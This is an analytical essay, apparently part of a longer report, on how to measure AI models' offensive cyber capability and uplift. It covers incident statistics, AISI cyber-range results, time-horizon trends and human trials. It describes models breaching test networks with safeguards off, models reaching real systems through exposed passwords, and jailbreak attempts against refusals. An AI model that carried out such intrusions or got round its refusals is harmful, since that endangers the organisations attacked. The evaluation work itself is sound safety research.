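The NCSC's annual review gives exact numbers that people often cite in discussions of AI. The 2026 edition covers the year to 31 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the totals for the year before.

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents needing NCSC support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
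| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

There were 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024. The number in this category, the most serious, more than doubled in one year and then fell below its starting level, while AI models improved throughout. These totals include attacks with and without AI, so they cannot serve as counts of AI-assisted cases in the counting model.

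The fall might reflect a change in definitions. In the 2025 review, "nationally significant" covered the top three categories of a scale that the NCSC shares with the police. Of the 204 incidents, none was in the top category, "national emergency", 18 were in the second, "highly significant", and 186 were in the third. Hinton asked the NCSC what had caused the fall and whether the agency had measured both years in the same way, but it had not replied when *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) came out on 3 November.

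The number of nationally significant incidents rose from 89 in 2024 to 204 in 2025, even though CPO Magazine (2025) described the overall totals for those years as comparable. In the year to August 2025, 48% of the incidents that needed support were nationally significant (Horne's launch speech that year said "over half"). A year later, only 24% were. The share of serious incidents therefore roughly doubled and then halved. Changes in classification could produce this pattern, but so could a few large attacks that each affected many organisations.

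The NCSC's caveats support the second explanation. According to Hinton, the NCSC doesn't comment on the fall in its review, but it warns that incidents don't follow a simple year-on-year trend and that past peaks often coincided with a small number of very significant incidents. It also says that its Early Warning alerts probably prevented some incidents. If so, the total could have fallen even as attackers became more active, because the NCSC had become better at stopping them.

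The review's year ended on 31 August, and the marked rise began in September, so the 80 incidents predate the rise and are not evidence against the November warning. If the rise appears in the review's figures, it will be in the 2027 edition.

According to the review, the NCSC's incident team had seen attackers use AI tools, but none of those uses had enabled a new class of attack. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. This is good evidence that attackers still rely on old methods, but it provides little evidence about uplift, because a phishing email counts as phishing whether a person spent a morning writing it or a model produced it as one of 500 versions in a minute.

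A total can also change as people repeat it. Horne's figure of more than 200 infrastructure incidents covered the year to May 2026, and RUSI reported that about 75% of them had suspected links to states. Computer Weekly's headline, *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026), attributed all 200 to states and shortened the period to five months, perhaps because somebody read "the year to May" as January to May. RUSI's version works out to about 12 or 13 suspected state-linked incidents a month, compared with 40 in the headline.

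### Two widely quoted percentages

Two figures from 2025, both about 80%, describe how widely criminals use AI, though they can look like evidence that AI had already taken over cybercrime. People seem to have made both claims stronger as they repeated them.

The first came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan business school and Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. The paper examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed 80.83% of those in 2024 to attackers who used AI. Others shortened this to the claim that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI.

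Even if the original figure is right, the short version doesn't follow from it. Suppose a gang carries out 300 attacks in a year and uses a chatbot once, to translate a ransom note. All 300 attacks are the work of a gang that uses AI, though AI played a part in only one.

The original figure was probably wrong as well, although its two decimal places made it look like a careful measurement. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's GTG-1002 report, pointed out that the paper gave no evidence when it described almost every major ransomware group as using AI. It even included Emotet, malware that criminals had been using since 2014, long before modern chatbots. In November 2025, after this criticism, MIT removed the paper from its website and posted a notice saying the paper was being revised.

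The second figure appears in *Threat Landscape 2025*, a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA wrote that by early 2025, AI-supported phishing campaigns "reportedly" made up more than 80% of the social engineering seen worldwide. Social engineering means tricking people into giving attackers access or money. The word "reportedly" suggests that ENISA took the number from another source.

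The most likely origin of ENISA's claim is a March 2025 report from KnowBe4, a company that sells training against phishing. KnowBe4 wrote that 82.6% of the phishing emails it had analysed showed some use of AI. If that is the source, ENISA's claim is much broader than the original. It covers social engineering worldwide, which also includes phone calls, text messages and fake job offers, rather than only the emails one company analysed. It also refers to "AI-supported campaigns" rather than emails showing "some use of AI", and a single campaign can send one email or a million.

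Other firms' estimates were very different. Darktrace's estimate for 2025, based on email length, was 33%. The two companies had different customers and different ways of detecting AI, and neither could check its results with the senders, so it would be unwise to rely on either number.

Even if the 80% figure is correct, it measures use of AI rather than uplift. Most office workers may also use AI for some of their emails by now, but that would not show whether the emails have improved. To measure uplift in phishing, someone would have to find out how many more people click on the AI-assisted emails than would have clicked on the emails the same criminals would have sent without AI.

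### When a trend is informative

People who compile threat reports can reasonably answer much of this criticism by arguing that their reports still show trends accurately. They may not know what fraction of attacks they see, but the trend is accurate if that fraction stays roughly the same every month.

In the counting model, comparing counts over time works when detection and recognition stay constant. If investigators recognise AI in 20% of cases and victims detect half of all break-ins in both June and December, a tripling of the count means that successful AI-assisted attacks also tripled. Such comparisons were least reliable in autumn 2026, when agencies were publishing new signs of AI use and attackers were moving to noisier tools.

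Even then, a very large rise can be informative, because neither detection nor recognition can exceed 100%. If five cases were recorded when victims detected 50% of break-ins and investigators recognised AI in 20% of the cases that involved it, perfect detection and recognition would raise the count tenfold, to fifty. A rise to 200 would mean that successful AI-assisted attacks had also increased. But the starting percentages are hard to know. If investigators had been recognising only 1% of cases, better recognition alone could multiply the count by a hundred.

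When investigators learn a new sign of AI use, they can also search for it in the files they kept from earlier break-ins. If they find 15 cases in November and then find 14 that they had missed in the August files, attackers' use of AI hardly changed and the investigators got better at detecting it. If they find only one in the August files, attackers' use of AI probably did rise. A threat report would be much more useful if it published both numbers instead of only the November total.

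Counts that don't depend on recognising AI avoid part of the problem. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, received 1,371 reports of cyber incidents between July and September 2026. Martin writes that this was a record for any three months, and that experts regard the ICO's figures as the best available measure of incident numbers. But the figures include only incidents that an organisation discovered and reported, and the ICO put most of the 1,371 in a category called "other".

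Two measures of British ransomware have moved in opposite directions. Reports of ransomware to the ICO fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 752 in 2024 and 620 in 2025, with 321 in the first nine months of 2026. Yet criminals had named about 350 British organisations on the leak sites they use to pressure victims, and Sophos put the increase on the previous year at roughly 50%. Both trends could be right if gangs increasingly steal files without locking them and the ICO does not count that as ransomware. Martin could not establish whether it does.

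The number of reports can also differ from the number of attacks. Reports involving charities and voluntary organisations rose from 79 to 145 between the second and third quarters of 2026. Criminals may have attacked many more charities, or they may have broken into one supplier that dozens of charities used, each of which then had to report it. More than a hundred British organisations reported the same incident after criminals attacked Blackbaud, a maker of fundraising software, in 2020.

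A trend is more convincing when several counts with different weaknesses agree. In the quarter that set the ICO's record, New Zealand's agency also recorded its highest number of incidents in two years, according to NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026). Google recorded 22 exploited zero-days in August, well above its earlier monthly figures, and Sophos counted more new names on leak sites worldwide in October than in any previous month. Reporting habits in Britain and New Zealand are unlikely to have changed at the same time, and leak-site counts don't depend on reporting habits in either country. Attacks probably increased in the second half of 2026, but most of these counts can't show whether AI was the cause.

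Even a perfectly measured rise in AI-assisted attacks would show only that attackers were using AI more, not how much it helped them. To estimate uplift from real attacks, investigators would need something that changed attackers' access to AI without changing much else. For example, an AI company might ban half of the criminal accounts it knows about in March and the other half in April, then compare how many organisations each group broke into during March. This would come close to a controlled trial, but no responsible company would leave known criminals active for a month to collect the data. Ordinary bans are less informative because companies ban the most dangerous users first, and those users often move to another model.

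### Floors and ceilings

Threat reports are better evidence of capability when they describe a confirmed success. If a model has done something in a real attack, it can do it, at least under the conditions of that attack. The success establishes a minimum level of capability, which later failures don't lower.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. These incidents show that the models could get into at least some real systems, but not that basic means were the best they could manage, because a model that can log in with an exposed password doesn't need a harder method.

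Defenders' successes also give a lower bound on AI capability. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the British government used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in its own networks. According to Martin, this found hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities. A model that found these vulnerabilities could also find them for a criminal with the same access, if its safeguards allowed it.

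The minimum AI capability that an attack demonstrates can be lower than it first appears. An attack is usually the work of a model, its tools and at least one person, so its success shows what they can do together. If an expert chose the target and corrected the model's mistakes, the case doesn't show that the model could have succeeded without the expert. A success also doesn't show that the model is reliable. If an attacker tries 10,000 organisations and gets into one, the success shows that the attack can work, but a defender would also want to know that the other 9,999 attempts failed.

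AI models may be capable of kinds of attack that do not appear in threat reports. Suppose a new model can find zero-days in well-protected software. For a threat report to include an example, attackers must have access to the model and choose to use it for this purpose. A victim must then notice the attack, and investigators must recognise that AI was involved. If the chances of these four things over a year are 50%, 20%, 50% and 20%, the chance of a recorded case is 1%.

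A reader who starts at 50% on whether the model has this ability should therefore fall only to 49.7% after a year without a recorded case. But if a recorded case would have been 90% likely had the model had the ability, the same reader should fall to 9%. The absence of recorded cases is good evidence that the model lacks the ability only when attackers had the model, wanted to use it and would have had trouble hiding it.

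These conditions are hardest to meet for the strongest models, which few attackers can use and companies sometimes withhold. When the NCSC wrote in November that attackers were exploiting nothing new, two models could already solve AISI's hardest practice network. According to KBY Technologies, that network contained no planted flaw.

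## What controlled tests show about models' hacking ability

People who test a model directly know details that investigators of real attacks rarely do, such as which model was used, how many times it tried and how often it failed. AISI publishes these details for its cyber ranges, and its results are among the best public evidence of what the strongest models can do when nobody is trying to stop them.

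### How AISI runs a cyber range

AISI builds a company network out of virtual machines, connects the model to it and sets an objective. A program called a scaffold runs the model's commands and returns the output, much as Artex does for attackers. The test ends when the model reaches the objective or uses up its budget. In Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, the model started on a Kali Linux machine that could reach the company's network, but the model had no username or password for that network. Zorz reports that AISI told the model only what to achieve.

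AISI sets the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. On The Last Ones, an earlier range, it allowed 100 million tokens per run. That total includes everything the model rereads, so it is less generous than it sounds. An agent that has built up 100,000 tokens of commands and results, and rereads them before each of its next hundred commands, uses ten million tokens, a tenth of the budget, on rereading alone.

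A model's token budget can determine whether it passes a test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, two of them about hacking (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Larger budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, including cybersecurity, and newer models generally reached higher scores when budgets were large. A low score on a small budget may therefore only mean that the model ran out of tokens. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, the model would have succeeded in at most half of its runs instead of all of them.

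AISI repeats each test, usually five or ten times per model, because models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can go very differently. On The Last Ones, it also counts how many of the attack's 32 steps each run completes, so a run that almost succeeds scores higher than one that fails at the start. McFadyen and colleagues say AISI told models whether they had completed the whole task but gave them no signals about their progress.

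The last setting is whether the model's safeguards are on. They were off for the OpenAI models on Zero Energy. With them on, an early refusal could have ended a run, and AISI would have measured how cautious the model was instead of how well it could hack.

### Results from April to December 2026

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company, from studying the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected partners, was the first model to do so. AISI reports that the model finished the attack in three of its ten runs and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

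Much of Mythos Preview's lead in average steps came from the three runs that completed every step. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and those three account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average.

Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the computers that control physical equipment (operational technology). It got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office systems, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

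AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten, making it the first model to complete both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs.

AISI planted weaknesses in both ranges for the models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim was to see whether a model could find its own way into a network whose designers had considered likely attacks and which security experts had reviewed. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company. The network's fictional owner does sensitive commercial research and keeps separate systems for its offices, network managers and researchers. The network managers must use a dedicated workstation,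 the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and security software watches for malicious activity. To succeed, a model had to take control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Zorz writes that the successful models formed hypotheses about how the services worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

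GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A professional penetration tester usually charges more than $168 for half a day. The headline figure in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, comes from the fastest of twelve runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is about three times as long and is a better measure of how long the model normally needs.

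Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the people who built the test had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### What ten or twelve runs can show

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve runs, so the usual 95% range for its true success rate is 74% to 100%. If the true rate were 74%, the model would still solve twelve runs in a row 2.7% of the time, because 0.74¹² is about 0.027. The range excludes only rates that would produce a result this extreme less than 2.5% of the time.

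| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |

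The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the earlier one, but this could easily be luck. Together, the two versions succeeded in nine of twenty runs. If they were equally good and those nine successes fell at random among the runs, one version would have at least three more successes than the other 37% of the time. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower three times, which the earlier version never did. That makes a real improvement more likely but doesn't show how large it was.

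A few runs are enough to tell two models apart when the difference between them is large. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol had made only five attempts at Zero Energy and failed them all, while the other model succeeded in all twelve of its attempts. Even with so few runs, chance would produce that split between two equally good models only about once in 6,000 times.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 11 of 11 counts only completed runs, so it also matters why any others ended. AISI would be right to leave out a run that ended because a server crashed, but one that ended because the model was taking too long would be closer to a failure. Counting one such run would lower the score to 11 of 12.

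None of these probability ranges accounts for differences between networks. Twelve runs on Zero Energy are evidence about that network and probably about similar ones. Runs on twelve different networks would be stronger evidence about companies in general, but using that many would presumably have taken AISI much longer than five months.

A low success rate can also be more worrying than it looks. An attacker who succeeds on 30% of attempts and can make five independent attempts will get in at least once 83% of the time. Against a live company, though, the first failure might alert somebody and make the remaining attempts harder.

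### The time-horizon measure

There are too few ranges to show a trend, so AISI also uses a large collection of shorter hacking tasks. It labels each task with the time a human expert would need, then works out how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds with a chosen probability.

If a model completes 95% of the tasks that take an expert five minutes, 80% of those that take 16 minutes, half of those that take an hour and hardly any that take a day, its horizon is 16 minutes at 80% reliability and an hour at 50%. Both figures measure how long the tasks take an expert, not how long they take the model. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 also has a 16-minute horizon at 80% reliability, on tasks like those in AISI's collection and with 2.5 million tokens per task.

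In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. With any single model left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Other researchers have found broadly similar rates. Figures for software engineering from METR, a research non-profit, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested ten security professionals to calibrate its own hacking tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could do tasks of about three hours. That figure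 is for 50% reliability, so it can't be compared directly with Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, seven months after Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5 had been exactly on the trend, the trend would have reached a horizon of about 45 minutes by then. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest tasks, which take an expert between eight and twelve hours.

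AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. It had little basis for saying more, because its longest task takes 12 hours, and the collection can't measure the time horizon of a model that completes all the long tasks. The task times are also uncertain, since AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

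AISI deliberately limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. It says that without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. But if newer models gain more from extra tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues found, a fixed budget understates both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

### Is a cyber range easier than a real company?

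AISI lists many caveats about Zero Energy, most of which suggest that a real company would be harder to attack. The range had automatic security software but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove the intruder. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well on its virtual machines. One of these, Credential Guard, shields login secrets in a computer's memory, so turning it off may have helped the models, whose goal was to obtain a login secret. The machines lacked any fixes issued from September 2026 onwards, though many real organisations are at least that far behind.

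A security team would be most likely to stop a slow attacker. If defenders had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and removing an intruder, an attack that took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would escape notice about 20% of the time. One that took 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would escape about 1% of the time. Both models had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but against these hypothetical defenders GPT-6.2 Astra would be nearly twenty times as likely to escape notice. On the earlier ranges, a model also wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't tell how quietly it could have worked if it had a reason to.

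The models also had an advantage that AISI did not intend. According to Zorz, a misconfigured router in the range let them disguise their traffic as coming from inside the company. They could then reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. This weakens the claim that the models can get through a well-designed network from the outside. But the mistake was accidental, and real network managers often make similar ones. A model that notices an error that AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC's reviewers all missed has shown a skill useful to an attacker.

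Some differences from real companies make the range harder. Zero Energy has no real staff, so the models couldn't trick anyone into giving away a password. It is also small and has none of the forgotten servers and old software that accumulate in most organisations and give attackers more ways in. But Zero Energy runs entirely on its own machines, while most companies now rely on outside cloud services to check who is logging in, so the test shows little about how well the models would cope with those services.

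OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. How much protection Astra's refusal rate provides depends on the attacker. Someone who needs one answer and can try ten times would have a 59% chance of getting it if the attempts were independent. Someone who wants the model to run a fifteen-hour intrusion has to get a long series of requests accepted, while OpenAI looks for suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to them. An outsider with an ordinary account therefore can't simply repeat what AISI did for $168. Someone who stole the model's files, or waited for an open-weight model of the same strength, might be able to.

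AISI also gave reasons to think its results understate what the models can do. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could all improve them. GPT-6.2 Astra already scored 12 out of 12, so it could improve only by solving the range faster and more cheaply, or by solving a harder one.

AISI's claim that the results are a floor is compatible with its caveats, because the floor applies only to the conditions it tested. The twelve successes show the minimum that GPT-6.2 Astra can do, with its safeguards off, to an undefended network like Zero Energy, but they don't establish a minimum chance of success against a bank with a security team on duty overnight. AISI expects to test other companies' models too, and until it does, its Zero Energy results can't show whether OpenAI's models are unusual.

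Tests against real products give a more mixed picture. On Irregular's FrontierCyber test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15%, 17% and zero. Sol's scores rose slightly from easy to hard, which suggests that the difficulty labels don't match what models find difficult, or that there were few challenges. Astra, which solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, failed more than a third of Irregular's easy challenges, while Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, succeeded on some of the hard ones. The Zero Energy results therefore exaggerate the difference between the two models, although the difference is large on both tests.

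### How big a leap was Mythos?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it called the model a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It also started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their software. Sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe, although a lack of attacks is weak evidence about what a model can do.

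Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached a different conclusion for each of the two skills. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, into a single scale. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

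Part of the disagreement came from people discussing two models with the same name. Some early comparisons used a pre-release version, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models, and the gap became clear only when researchers published harder ones.

The sceptics have a better case on finding flaws, although the figures at first seem strongly against them. Across 21 notable organisations, serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview arrived. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

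But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If an older model finds one flaw for every $1,000 spent, it might find nearly a hundred times as many with a hundred times the budget, at least until the easy ones run out. To measure how much of the difference comes from the model, someone would have to give an old model and a new one the same budget and the same code. The best models had already come close to completing every public test of this kind that Epoch AI knew of.

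One case comes close to a controlled test. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that older models were already very good. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left, so even a better model would have found little.

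A start-up called AISLE claimed that even small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This supports the sceptics only a little, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is far easier than finding it among millions of lines. Mythos Preview does seem to have improved the checking of suspected flaws. It can often write a working exploit for one, which proves the flaw is real, so people spend less time on false alarms. This could greatly help a maintainer who receives hundreds of reports a week, and also a criminal who wants to know which of a hundred possible flaws to use.

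The debate was about a single model, and by autumn at least one other model was well ahead of it. Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, in which models have to complete an attack from beginning to end, and told Epoch AI that the scores are comparable between companies. In June, Mythos Preview scored 29% and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 37%. Irregular later recorded 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

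### Trials with people

Researchers need trials with people to measure uplift as well as capability. Meta ran an early one in 2024 as part of its CyberSecEval 3 security tests. It recruited 62 of its own employees, some experts in hacking and the others technical staff without that experience. Each person spent an hour on a hacking exercise with only the internet to help, then an hour on a different one with Meta's Llama 3 405B. Meta found no statistically significant improvement. Everyone used the model second, which weakens the comparison because they had already practiced for an hour but may also have been tired.

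The trial that AISI commissioned from RAND was larger and used random assignment. Aguirre and colleagues gave half of their 157 participants access to leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone attempted three attack chains. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder two, with or without AI.

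The researchers called the uplift generally insignificant, but that doesn't mean there was none. Suppose 8 of 40 novices finish without AI and 15 of 40 finish with it. The difference is about 18 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 37, so the data are compatible with both no benefit and a large benefit. A larger trial could help distinguish between these possibilities. The harder attack chains are also uninformative, because if nobody in either group finishes, the measured uplift is zero even if the model got people most of the way there.

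AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to keep going. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, though this result was not significant either. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, so the true gain could be larger.

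Safeguards were on in this trial, and half of the people with AI were refused at least once. Of those, 40% had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore measured roughly how much help a member of the public would have got from a chatbot in late 2025, whereas AISI's Zero Energy test measured what a model could do without safeguards.

Sperisen and colleagues also had newer agents attempt the same challenges, using Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved all of them at a total cost of less than $20, taking under an hour on each, whereas the participants in the trial had eight hours. The operator wrote simple prompts that drew on no real knowledge of hacking. The models were newer and could now run commands themselves instead of giving advice in a chat window, so the comparison can't show which change made the difference.

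This second study had no control group, so strictly speaking it measured capability rather than uplift. But in the earlier trial, nearly everyone working without AI failed the harder challenges. When almost nobody can do a task unaided, a model that does it alone provides uplift close to 100 percentage points to anyone who can install the software. Combining the two studies this way is reasonable for these challenges, but less so for an attack on a company with defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge when they call for tests that include defenders.

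In a trial in China published in November 2026, Yu and colleagues matched 40 experienced testers into 20 pairs with similar penetration testing experience, then chose at random which member of each pair could use AI. In a small trial, matching makes it less likely that chance will put most of the best testers in one group. Each person had eight hours to attack a separate copy of the same network. The AI group used Claude Code connected to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it rarely refused requests during authorised testing. The FBI found attackers running Artex mostly on DeepSeek's Flash models, so the AI setup in this trial is probably closer than those in the others to what real attackers were using at the time.

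People with AI found more genuine weaknesses, on more machines, than people without it, and more of them got results on the internal network. However, someone working without AI got the highest individual score. The model never got into an internal machine on its own, so at this level of AI, a person and a model together could do things the model couldn't do alone. The test covered one agent on one network, and a stronger model might well have got further.

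The scoring explains how that agent could outscore the average unaided tester without getting inside. A complete takeover of a machine earned eight points and a minor piece of security information earned one, so eight minor findings on the outer machines counted as much as one takeover. An agent can collect many minor findings because it can keep searching without tiring, but a takeover would be more useful to a thief.

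The AI group also strayed much more often onto machines they had no permission to test. A professional who does this could end up in court. A criminal has no permission to be on any of the machines anyway, so the only added risk for him is perhaps that somebody notices.

A much larger comparison than RAND's reached the opposite conclusion about who benefits most from AI. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that didn't. Experienced teams were considerably more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. Unless the organisers assigned the agents at random, which would be unusual in a public contest, the teams with agents may have differed from the others in other ways. For example, beginners who entered with an agent might have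 hoped it would do everything, and been less keen to learn than those who entered without one. RAND's study of 157 people is better evidence about uplift because of how the researchers assigned them.

None of these trials used a model as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra. If such a model could solve the whole exercise alone, the people in the AI group would only need to start it and wait, and the trial would mostly measure whether they could set up the software. To measure the value of human skill, researchers would need a target that the model can't yet hack by itself, such as a network with people defending it.

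## How threat intelligence shapes tests and capability thresholds

Self-contained puzzles are the easiest hacking tests to build and score, but a model can be good at them and bad at the parts of an attack that slow criminals down in practice. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from real attacks instead. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, could use records from Google's threat analysts and from Mandiant, so they could trace every step from an observed attack to a test.

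### From 12,000 misuse cases to 50 challenges

The team began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, including the misuse of Gemini that Google had reported in January 2025. It added Mandiant's reconstructions of break-ins and a public database of major incidents. It then picked seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two common attacks on websites, and zero-day attacks. The team favoured attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

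The team then estimated which stages cost attackers the most. Ten Google security experts considered 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. For each stage, they estimated how many working days a Google expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI, plus any direct expenses. The team priced the labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a *bottleneck* if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

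| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Building the attack tools | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivering them to the victim | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installing lasting access | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
| Communicating with infected machines | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
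| Stealing data or causing damage | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

The $525,000 average in the last row comes almost entirely from one case, the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020, in which the attackers hid malicious code in a company's software updates. Without SolarWinds, the average is $16,500. The shares of cost are a better guide than the dollar figures, and they also depend less on the assumed salary of $500,000. Few criminals earn that much, but a lower salary would reduce the labour cost of every stage by the same proportion.

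The choice of attacker matters more. A Google expert might need months to build a piece of malware, while a criminal might rent something similar from another criminal for a few hundred dollars. The most expensive stage of the attack for the expert would then be one of the cheapest for the criminal.

Finally, the team chose 50 challenges that tested skills needed at the bottlenecks. The challenges came from the private collection of Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Some required the model to find and exploit a flaw, some to avoid detection, and some to attack a small simulated network. The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge.

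Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues also broke the results down by skill. Gemini succeeded on 40% of challenges in operational security, which means avoiding detection and hiding who is responsible, 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. If each challenge counted towards one skill, these percentages fit scores of 6 out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16. One more success would have doubled the reconnaissance score, so the order of the bottom two skills shouldn't be given much weight.

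Many of Gemini's failures were basic, such as mistyping commands, making up options and repeatedly trying small variations on something that hadn't worked. The team concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities and that AI was mainly adding speed and scale. Google's threat analysts had said much the same two months earlier, but the two conclusions are only partly independent because both draw on the same records of Gemini misuse. The test added new evidence, but only about a small, cheap model on a tight budget.

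The paper's most useful finding was that other people's tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and mostly neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access, even though attackers were already trying to use AI for these. The team found this by mapping the existing tests to the stages of an attack.

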